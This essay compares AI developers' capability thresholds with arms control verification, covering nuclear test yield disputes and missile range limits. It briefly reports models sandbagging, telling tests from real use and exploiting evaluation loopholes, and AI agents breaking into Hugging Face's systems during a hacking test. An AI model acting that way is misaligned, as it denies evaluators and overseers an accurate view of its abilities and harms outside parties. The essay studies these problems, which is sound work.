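# Gaming AI capability thresholds, and what arms control verification teaches

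## What does a capability threshold commit a developer to?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer has said it will act. Examples include the ability to walk an amateur through making a biological weapon, or to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The promised action is usually to add safeguards, such as tighter security around the model, limits on who may use it, and filters on what it will answer. Some developers have also promised to stop work until the safeguards are ready. A safety framework is the published policy in which a developer ties its thresholds to safeguards.

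Governments have made promises of this kind in arms control for about a century. Treaties have limited the tonnage of warships, the energy of nuclear test explosions and the range of missiles, and governments then argued, sometimes for decades, about what the limit covered, whether somebody had exceeded it and who had the right to inspect. AI developers have begun to have the same arguments about capability, which is much harder to measure than a ship's tonnage.

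Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar ones within months (Anthropic, 2026). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks, and four more have joined since. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that helped devise such frameworks, counted twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Eight of the twelve set out conditions for halting development. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International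 AI Safety Report*.

### One threshold in its own words

The central table of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) lists thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do about each one, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first row covers "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, roughly those that somebody already knows how to make. A model meets this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain, and then use, such weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

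That wording gives no unit for measuring how much help is significant. A model's help might count if it saves a determined student three months, or only if the student would have failed without it. A 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests does specify a number, even if a test's yield is hard to measure from outside.

In the second column, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections. These include classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen what goes into and out of the model), access controls for trusted users exempt from this screening, bounties for people who find ways around the screening, and various security controls. The third column sets a different kind of standard, a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model's weights (the numbers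 that make up the trained model).

The two columns are nearly the same for this row, and Anthropic expects to meet both. They differ more further down the table. Where models could automate the work of large research teams, the industry column lists security roughly at RAND SL4, which is meant to stop thieves working for a state, while the company column lists research projects on security, comprehensive logging of AI development, and tests of the model's behavior. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations as a whole that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

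Anthropic still promises to delay some models, but only in an appendix and only for models that cross the automated-research threshold. It will hold back such a model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and that its own precautions fall short of theirs. In other circumstances it "would strongly consider pausing". What the threshold commits Anthropic to therefore depends on which row and column of the table apply and on what its competitors are doing.

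### Ceilings and triggers

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, gave the general form of these promises in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If Y isn't ready, the developer waits. Karnofsky calls this an if-then commitment. Part of its appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models next year can sign it alongside skeptics who think such models will never arrive and so expect to pay for little beyond some testing.

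Under an if-then commitment, the threshold is a trigger, which a developer may cross if it then puts the required safeguards in place. Most treaty limits are ceilings, which a party must not cross at all. A state that sets off a 200-kiloton explosion under a 150-kiloton ceiling has broken the treaty, whatever precautions it took. A developer breaks its commitment only if its model crosses the threshold and the safeguards don't follow, so an outsider who wants to accuse it must establish both facts.

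Google DeepMind calls its triggers Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines each one as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines a trigger with a ceiling, using two levels called High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI may release such a model once it judges that its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. The Critical level is therefore a ceiling only until OpenAI sets its own standard for safeguards, after which it becomes a trigger.

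### The cost of declaring a crossing

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model then in development. A model has this ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened systems without a human, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a one-line goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, but it did not announce a complete halt.

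Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring was using roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. The new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

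The threshold accounts for only part of the burden on OpenAI. OpenAI ties the two-week pause to an incident shortly before, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. But some of the burden did follow from the finding about Astra, including the monitoring of every use of the model with tools. A developer that looked at the same evidence and concluded that the model fell just short of the threshold would have avoided that part.

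This gives the developer a reason not to declare that it has reached a threshold. A state under a ceiling also has a reason to hide a violation, but a rival state is usually watching for it. Under a trigger, the developer makes the declaration and also bears its consequences. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis from the research institute GovAI, report that this problem was among Anthropic's reasons for dropping its earlier promise to pause. They write that higher thresholds meant very costly safeguards or a full stop, so the company "was incentivized not to declare them".

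Two cases count against the most cynical reading of this incentive. OpenAI did declare a crossing, and Anthropic switched on its stricter protections in May 2025 while still unsure whether its model had crossed the line. But Anthropic says those protections came at a reasonable cost, and announcing that a model is dangerously good at something also advertises its ability. The known cases are also a skewed sample, since a crossing that nobody declares leaves no announcement to count.

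### Proxies, and what happens when people aim at them

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, defends thresholds mainly on the grounds that setting them in advance gives everyone time to prepare and a standard to hold the developer to. Without a threshold, developers make safety decisions ad hoc, with a finished product waiting for release.

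Ideally, a threshold would be set on risk itself. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail, but both are lacking for AI. At the other extreme, a rule can count the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely connected with harm. Capability lies between risk and computing power, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "an indirect proxy for risk", that is, a measurable substitute for the risk itself.

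Capability is also hard to measure, so developers use a second proxy for it. Karnofsky's primer describes the experiment that would settle the weapons question. Determined amateurs would be given basic equipment and the model, told to produce and release a weapon, and compared with a group that has no model. Nobody can run this experiment, but a laboratory could set tasks of similar difficulty using a harmless substitute, at considerable expense. In 2024, developers mostly ran quick question-and-answer tests that were deliberately easier than the real task. If a model fails such a test despite a serious attempt to get its best work, it probably can't do the real task, but passing doesn't show that it can.

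Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick biology tests. The company could then no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and those results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

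So far this section has assumed that nobody is trying to fool the test. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, covers cases where somebody has a reason to. Under this law, a measure that tracked something well tends to stop tracking it once people start basing decisions on it. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, but the law applies more generally. A school whose funding depends on exam results can improve them by teaching better or by teaching to the exam, which is easier.

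The familiar kind of gaming in AI inflates scores, as when test questions leak into the training data and the model recites the answers. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI was concerned enough about this to build a new set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on those too. A safety threshold gives the developer a reason to want a low score, which takes much less work to produce than an inflated one. The developer can leave out a tool, write a careless prompt, or stop the test early.

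### Four places to game a threshold

A developer can game a threshold without lying, or even planning to game it, by settling every doubtful call in the way that suits it. The four places where this can happen are the definition, the measurement, the response and the outside check.

OpenAI's definition of its High threshold in biology compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were the AI models already on sale, the same new model would add almost nothing and fall below the threshold, even though neither its abilities nor the tests of them had changed.

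Measurement depends on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to bring out everything a model can do. A model that seems harmless in a plain conversation may prove far more capable with other prompts, further training or extra software. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, and it can come from the developer, through its choices about the test, or from the model itself. OpenAI lists sandbagging by models as a research topic and suggests finding a test that overcomes it or else assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

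A developer can also measure honestly, declare that its model has crossed a threshold, and then do too little in response. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI itself judges whether this large improvement, combined with several other layers of protection, is enough. Anthropic's "strong argument" leaves similar discretion, since someone has to decide what counts as strong.

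Companies nearly always make this decision themselves, an arrangement Williams and Freund describe as a company "grading its own homework". At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final determination, and the board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case rests heavily on the risks that competitors are already creating. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders makes recommendations, which senior management can accept or reject, under the oversight of a board committee. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important material, or when the trust asks for it.

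Arms control has two standard answers to that complaint. National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors, which it can use to observe a rival without permission. On-site inspection gives the other party or an international body access to the place where the evidence is, but requires the host's consent. Outsiders can question an AI model after release, usually with its safeguards on, but while a model is still in training, a distant observer can detect very little that would reveal what it can do. Even with underground nuclear explosions, which send seismic waves through the whole planet, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed for years about how large the explosions were.

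## How was the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests measured and disputed?

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on July 3, 1974. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, given as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The two countries had agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the air, in space and under water, so the treaty only needed to limit underground tests. A companion treaty in 1976 set the same limit for individual explosions used to dig canals or do other civil work, so that neither country could disguise a weapon test as engineering.

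The 150-kiloton limit came out of a hurried negotiation. The director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the American offer to 150, after learning overnight that the secretary of defense insisted on at least that much. This account comes from *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). Van der Vink and Paine think the needs of the American weapons program determined the limit, since seismometers abroad could have monitored any of the three. They plainly favored a complete ban on testing, and this affects their account. The limit didn't take effect until the spring of 1976, and before then the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times that yield.

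The original protocol contained a remedy for the measurement problem that followed. On ratification, each side would give the other the yields of two tests for each geologically distinct part of its test sites. The other side could then calibrate its instruments by comparing their readings with the known yields. But the Senate didn't ratify the treaty. Jimmy Carter set it aside because he hoped for a complete ban, and in the 1980s some senators held back because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The data that might have settled their doubts were due only after ratification, and the exchange didn't take place until June 1988. Both governments said throughout that they were observing the limit.

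### How a seismogram becomes a yield

An underground explosion sends a compression wave through the surrounding rock, much as sound travels through air. Seismologists call it the P wave, for "primary", because it arrives first. It passes through the deep Earth and can be recorded thousands of kilometers away, so the United States could monitor Soviet tests by national technical means, with no equipment on Soviet soil.

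To get a magnitude, an analyst measures the largest swing in the first few seconds of the P wave (A, in nanometers of ground motion) and the time that one full swing takes (T, in seconds). Then:

magnitude = log(A/T) + B

The logarithm is to base 10, and B corrects for the weakening of the wave with distance. Stations record different magnitudes for the same explosion because the rock under some of them amplifies the wave. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, gives a typical standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units for single stations. Correcting for each station's known peculiarities reduces this to between 0.1 and 0.15, and analysts then average the readings from many stations.

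Seismologists then convert the magnitude into a yield. No law of physics gives the conversion in advance, so they plot the magnitudes of explosions whose yields are known, fit a line through the points, and use it to estimate the yields of other explosions. In the 1970s, American analysts knew the yields of American tests and of some French tests in the Sahara, but of hardly any Soviet tests, so they used a line based mostly on tests in Nevada.

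After more than fifteen years of further work, seismologists had a separate line for each country's main test site. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give both, with Y for the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Kazakhstan (the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk): magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose the stations agree on a magnitude of 6.0. To get the yield, an analyst subtracts the formula's constant from the magnitude, divides by the slope, and raises 10 to the resulting power. With the Kazakhstan formula, 1.55 divided by 0.75 is 2.07, which gives about 117 kilotons. With the Nevada formula, 2.08 divided by 0.81 is 2.57, which gives about 370 kilotons. An analyst who used the Nevada formula for a Kazakhstan test would therefore mistake a legal test for one at about two and a half times the limit.

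The reason is the temperature of the rock far below. Nevada lies in a geologically active region, where the hot upper mantle absorbs much of the P wave's energy. Kazakhstan sits on old, cold rock, which passes the wave on with little loss. American officials had met this problem in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an island off Alaska and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons, according to van der Vink and Paine's history.

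Seismologists can apply the Nevada formula to Soviet tests by subtracting a fixed amount, called the bias correction, from each magnitude to allow for the difference between the sites. Changing the correction by only a tenth of a magnitude unit changes the estimated yield by about a third. A Kazakhstan test at exactly 150 kilotons should have a magnitude of about 6.08. The table shows the yield that the Nevada formula gives for that magnitude.

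| Bias correction | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

The formulas themselves carry some error. A slightly different pair, which the National Academies quote, turns the uncorrected 467 into about 420.

### Half a correction

The US Air Force office that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect. The Carter administration complained in private, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the readings needed a bias correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. According to Van der Vink and Paine, the panel deliberately accepted overestimating some Soviet tests so that it could be fairly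 sure of never underestimating one.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2. Evernden was a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey who had helped establish the bias in the early 1970s, and Marsh was a defense analyst at Argonne National Laboratory. They write that the evidence in 1977 already pointed to a correction of at least 0.40 for the Kazakhstan site.

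With a half-size correction of 0.2, a test at the limit looks like one of about 264 kilotons. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because every test at the site reads high by roughly the same proportion. A long run of high readings then looks like a policy of cheating. Through the 1980s the executive branch repeatedly told Congress that the Soviet Union had committed "likely" violations. People who alleged cheating put the yields at 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*. The low end of that range is about what the half-size correction gives for a legal test at the limit.

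### False alarms from random error

Seismic yield estimates have random error even when the site correction is perfect. US officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two at 95% confidence. For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The other 5% is split evenly above and below that range, so the test has a 2.5% chance, or 1 in 40, of being measured above 300 kilotons.

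If a country carries out twenty such tests, the chance that all twenty read below 300 kilotons is 0.975 to the twentieth power, or about 60%. So there is about a 40% chance that at least one test reads as double the limit or more, even though the country has never broken it. Smaller readings above the limit are more common. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates a 92% chance that at least one test in twenty reads 225 kilotons or more. About half of all tests at the limit will read above 150.

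The "factor of two" uncertainty referred to 90% confidence in 1974, but by the 1980s officials were using it for 95%. The 1988 study says the old standard amounts to a factor of about 2.5 at 95% confidence, though the bell curve it assumes gives a figure nearer 2.3. It also calls a factor of two out of date, because seismologists could combine measurements of P waves with those of waves that travel along the surface or through the crust. The random errors in these measurements are largely independent, and three independent methods, each good to a factor of two, give a factor of about 1.5 together. The study estimated that this approach could measure large Soviet tests to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 without calibration, and 1.3 with it.

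The accuracy of yield estimates greatly affects when a government can accuse another of breaking the limit. Suppose it wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm over twenty tests at 150 kilotons. If its estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, it can accuse only when an estimate exceeds about 400 kilotons, and it will miss four out of five tests at 300. If they are accurate to within a factor of 1.3, it can accuse at about 220 kilotons and will catch 99% of tests at 300.

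The chance that one 300-kiloton test reads at 150 or less is about 1 in 40, and the chance that three in a row do so is 1 in 64,000. The second figure assumes that the errors are independent, which wasn't true of the American readings. Most of the uncertainty about large Soviet tests came from the site correction, and an error there shifts all the readings in the same direction. A country can exploit such an error if it knows that its tests read low. It can't exploit random error this way, because a 300-kiloton test is as likely to read above 300 as below.

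Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators on nuclear testing, however, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test the United States estimated at 150 kilotons might have "with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". A senator could easily have concluded that the Soviets were almost certain to get away with testing at double the limit. In 1988, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency went further and treated the inability to verify compliance as evidence of violations. Van der Vink and Paine report that when asked why the administration thought violations likely, the director said the United States couldn't yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

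### The tolerance for slight breaches

Bomb designers can't predict a yield exactly. When the Ford administration sent the treaty to the Senate in July 1976, it included an understanding that both countries had accepted, which people in the field called the "whoops" clause. One or two "slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, but they would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

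The clause covers mistakes by a bomb's designers, not by the seismologists who measure its yield, but the two are hard to tell apart from abroad. A reading of 170 kilotons might come from a legal test that the stations overestimated, a bomb that exploded with more force than its makers expected, or a deliberate breach. The clause also gives no figure for "slight". A country could therefore plan a breach or two and claim they were accidents, a risk that the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged. The Office advised against setting a limit just below a yield that would be especially useful to a country that cheated.

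The office compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit. A reading of 160 kilotons against a limit of 150 is like driving 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone, which would not draw a ticket. Driving 65 would, and the equivalent is a reading of 180 to 190 kilotons, at which a violation becomes likely. This standard works less well when measurements are less accurate. If readings are accurate only to within a factor of two, more than a quarter of tests at exactly 150 kilotons would produce readings above 185.

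### The case that the Soviets were cheating

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that the bias correction had hidden Soviet violations. According to the paper, American instruments recorded Soviet tests far above the limit in 1976, and the Carter White House responded by ordering a new method that halved the estimates. The paper said that the estimates then nearly doubled within a year of the change.

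The argument doesn't depend on the size of the correction. Two explosions at the same site send their waves through the same rock, so analysts can compare their sizes without knowing the true yield of either. The large tests after 1978 were about twice the size of those between 1976 and 1978. If the earlier tests were near 150 kilotons, the later ones were near 300. The later tests could be legal only if the earlier ones were below 75 kilotons, which would mean the Soviet Union had used less than half of its allowance for almost three years. The Heritage Foundation wrote that this "strains credulity", given the Soviet record with other treaties. It also argued that the Soviets had a motive to exceed the limit, because they were bringing in new missiles with large warheads and would hardly have deployed them without tests well above it.

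The jump was real, and even Evernden and Marsh, who were arguing for the other side, report that the highest Soviet magnitudes rose from 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976. On either site's formula, yield roughly tripled. But comparing two groups of tests can't establish which group was at 150 kilotons, so the argument depends on a guess about how the Soviets would behave.

The 1988 study for Congress offered other possible explanations. Yields at the Kazakhstan site had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. The Soviets might also have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island where they had carried out all their very large tests before 1976. In that case, Kazakhstan's early readings were low because the larger tests were still taking place on Novaya Zemlya. The study also noted that in July 1987 the Soviets had invited American scientists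 to calibrate the Kazakhstan site. Calibration improves estimates of past tests as well as future ones, so a government that had been cheating there for a decade would have had good reason not to offer it.

### The case that they were not

Evernden and Marsh first estimated yields from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and are largely unaffected by the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet tests, P waves and the uncorrected Nevada formula gave yields three to four times larger than Rayleigh waves did. The two estimates agreed with a bias correction of 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Kazakhstan, but not with the official 0.2 at either site. Differences in P-wave travel times, which also depend on the temperature of the rock, gave 0.45 for Kazakhstan as well.

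They then checked the correction against evidence from outside seismology. The first stage of a thermonuclear weapon yields some 10 to 20 kilotons, and a country developing such weapons has to test that stage often. With no correction, the first three years of Soviet underground testing appear to include no tests between 10 and 14 kilotons and a strange cluster around 100. As the correction grows, the pattern comes to resemble the first three years of American testing. Warhead yields also support a larger correction. The CIA estimated from non-seismic evidence that several new Soviet warheads yielded 300 to 600 kilotons. The official correction put five big tests before 1976 at 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead, while a correction of 0.35 put them between 400 and 500. This is weaker evidence than the Rayleigh waves, since it assumes that Soviet designers worked much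 as American ones did.

Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh estimated that five large Soviet tests in Kazakhstan exceeded the limit, with yields ranging from 155 to 195 kilotons and averaging about 175. They suggested that the rock at the site or a small flaw in the formula might explain the excess, and argued that the Soviets would gain nothing technically by testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. But they left open the possibility that the five tests really were somewhat too large.

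The Office of Technology Assessment printed lower estimates by Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and colleagues. Using P waves alone, they put the six largest Kazakhstan tests from 1976 to 1986 at between 140 and 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. Adding surface waves where they were available brought the average to 150. Sykes used a smaller correction than Evernden and Marsh and still got lower yields, so the two groups must also have differed over the magnitudes or the formula. Their estimates differed by 25 kilotons, even though both groups believed that the Soviets were complying.

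With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit. When the office applied the same method to American tests, about the same number seemed to exceed it. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, concluded from statistical studies that the Soviets were observing a yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

### Measuring from the next hole

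Both camps wanted better data. The Heritage Foundation called for measuring yields with a cable at the test site, and the Reagan administration made this its condition for ratifying the treaty. The American version was called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). Workers drill a second hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and instruments at the surface record how fast. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so an analyst who knows the surrounding rock can work out the yield from the rate of shortening.

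This method is still a proxy, though officials called it a direct measurement, and it requires a much shorter chain of inference than a P wave recorded in Norway. Van der Vink and Paine list its weak points. At yields near 150 kilotons, an error of one meter in the distance between bomb and cable shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which time window of data the analyst uses. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, a window of 4.5 milliseconds gives estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. A window of 3.7 milliseconds lowers the average to 60, but an analyst needs experience with that kind of rock to know which window to pick. If the bomb sits at one end of its canister, the apparent yield can change by a factor of three or four.

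The administration claimed, based on four trials in Nevada, that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. It now treated that figure as the standard for adequate verification, although a factor of two had been good enough in 1974. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismology could also reach 1.3 at a calibrated site. It advised using the CORRTEX cable on a few explosions to correct the seismic formula, and then no longer using it, since it required drilling a hole near each bomb.

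### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests from inside the test site. The American test came first, in Nevada in August, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. According to the *Washington Post*, CORRTEX measurements showed a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons. By the standard the United States had been applying to Soviet tests, this was a likely violation of the 150-kiloton limit.

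The State Department said the test had conformed to the limit, and the chief American negotiator said the yield was clearly below it. They may well have been right, since a true yield of 140 kilotons is well within a factor of 1.3 of either reading. But Soviet officials could have made the same argument about their own tests. The Soviet news agency TASS headlined its story "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'" and reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials had called that kind of instrument unreliable.

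The Soviet test followed near Semipalatinsk on September 14. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from the test's surface waves and P waves. They used formulas that seismologists had worked out before the test, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the result. The US government refused to release the yield of this test, or the yields the Soviets had given it for five earlier tests, even though Moscow had agreed to publication.

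The two governments then finished a new verification protocol after years of negotiation. It let each side measure the other's tests with cables on site and seismometers inside the testing country when the planned yield was above 50 kilotons. Inspectors could also visit the site for tests planned above 35 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on September 25, 1990, and it entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on October 24, so the protocol never measured a Soviet explosion while it was in force.

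### What later evidence showed

The United States softened its charge of cheating before the treaty took effect. In February 1990 the Bush administration's report to Congress dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

Soviet scientists had meanwhile begun to publish yields. A 1989 article in the journal *Atomnaya Energiya* covered 96 explosions at the Kazakhstan site, and a station in Norway had good recordings of waves through the Earth's crust for four of them. Van der Vink and Paine report that all four fell within a factor of 1.3 of the line relating wave size to yield. These results show that distant seismometers were about as good as CORRTEX, though they can't prove that the Soviets kept to the treaty, because the explosions took place before it.

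The Pentagon's research agency later obtained yields for over 40 tests at Novaya Zemlya, according to Fisk, Gray and colleagues (1992) in *Multivariate Seismic Calibration for the Novaya Zemlya Test Site*. For Balapan, part of the Kazakhstan site, *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reports that a new formula fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s remarkably well. The good fit doesn't quite prove that Russia announced the true yields, because if it had halved every one, a formula with a different constant would fit just as well. The 1988 experiment helps to rule this out, because American equipment was at the site for that explosion.

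The later formulas settle the argument about the correction. At 150 kilotons, they give a difference of 0.40 magnitude units between Nevada and Kazakhstan, twice the official American figure. Allowing for that difference removes most of the supposed excess, though some may remain. A magnitude of 6.2, the highest that Evernden and Marsh report for the period after 1976, gives about 215 kilotons on the Khalturin and colleagues formula, while 6.1 gives 158. Averages from different sets of stations can easily differ by 0.1, and a 300-kiloton test should have registered only about 6.3, so P waves alone are weak evidence against the charge of testing at double the limit. Surface waves make the evidence considerably stronger. They don't exclude a handful of tests at 160 or 170 kilotons, but the 1976 understanding would have excused one or two of those a year if they were accidents.

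## How were limits on missile range evaded?

A missile has no single range, whereas an underground explosion has one yield, even if seismologists disagree about what it was. How far a missile flies depends on the weight it carries, the fuel in its tanks, when its engine shuts off and the path it takes, all of which its owner chooses. A limit on range therefore has to specify a load and a kind of flight, or the owner will choose whichever ones suit its purposes.

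Governments agreed on three well-known range limits between 1987 and 1991: one on missile exports, one on Iraq, and one on American and Soviet land-based missiles. Range meant something different in each.

### Trading payload for range

Since 1987, the countries in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) have agreed to restrict exports of missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction. The strictest category in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers.

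Imagine a missile with 4,000 kg of propellant and 1,000 kg of structure, which its maker sells as a 250-kilometer missile with a 1,000 kg warhead. Its speed when the fuel runs out is:

speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass at burnout)

With the 1,000 kg warhead, the missile weighs 6,000 kg at launch and 2,000 kg at burnout. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is 1.10. With a 500 kg warhead, the masses are 5,500 and 1,500 kg, the ratio is 3.67, and the logarithm is 1.30. The exhaust speed is the same in both cases, so the lighter load makes the missile about 18% faster. Range grows with the square of the speed, so it rises by about 40%, to 350 kilometers. This calculation ignores drag, the speed lost to gravity while the engine burns, and the curvature of the Earth.

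| Payload | Mass ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 3.00 | 250 km |
| 750 kg | 3.29 | 293 km |
| 500 kg | 3.67 | 350 km |
| 250 kg | 4.20 | 427 km |
| None | 5.00 | 537 km |

The missile passes 300 kilometers once the warhead weighs less than about 715 kg. Estimates for real missiles show a similar effect. *The Great Iraqi Missile Mystery* (Cordesman, 2003) cites an estimate by Robert Schmucker, a former UN inspector, that an improved version of a small Iraqi missile would carry 300 kg for 230 kilometers, or 200 kg for 300 kilometers.

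Under the MTCR's rules, governments reviewing a sale must consider that range and payload can be traded against each other, so they should judge the "250-kilometer" missile by how far it goes with 500 kg. The same test applies to a missile offered with a payload just under the weight limit. If a maker says a similar missile carries 450 kg for 400 kilometers, the formula gives it a range of about 385 kilometers with 500 kg.

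The MTCR's definitions close some other gaps. "Range" means the farthest the missile could go with full tanks, on the best trajectory and in still air. Operating restrictions and the reach of a data link don't count. Iraq later declared a range of about 80 kilometers for a drone it was converting from a training jet, but that figure was set by the limits of the ground control station, which would be irrelevant under the MTCR definition. "Payload" includes fuzes, decoys and any brackets that can be removed without damaging the structure, so a seller can't get the figure down to 490 kg by not counting them.

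A government that approved the imaginary sale because of the number in the brochure would be misapplying the rules but not violating a treaty, because the MTCR guidelines are only an informal standard, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. The sale would defeat the purpose of the 300-kilometer line, and the exporting government would have done the calculation itself.

### Iraq's 150-kilometer cap

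Iraqi engineers had made this trade on a large scale in the 1980s. Iraq was at war with Iran, and its Soviet-made Scud-B missiles, with a range of about 300 kilometers, couldn't reach Tehran. In 1986 engineers began a crash project to reduce the warhead, enlarge the fuel tanks and adapt the guidance system. About a year later the new missile, Al Hussein, flew more than 600 kilometers, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). (UNMOVIC was the United Nations inspection body for Iraq from 1999; its predecessor was UNSCOM.) Iraq fired 189 of these missiles at Tehran and other Iranian cities in early 1988. It also planned a successor that would carry 200 kg instead of 300 and reach 950 kilometers.

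After the Gulf War, the Security Council barred Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. Iraq could still build shorter-range ones, so it kept its missile engineers and much of its equipment. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that this "positioned Iraq with a breakout capability".

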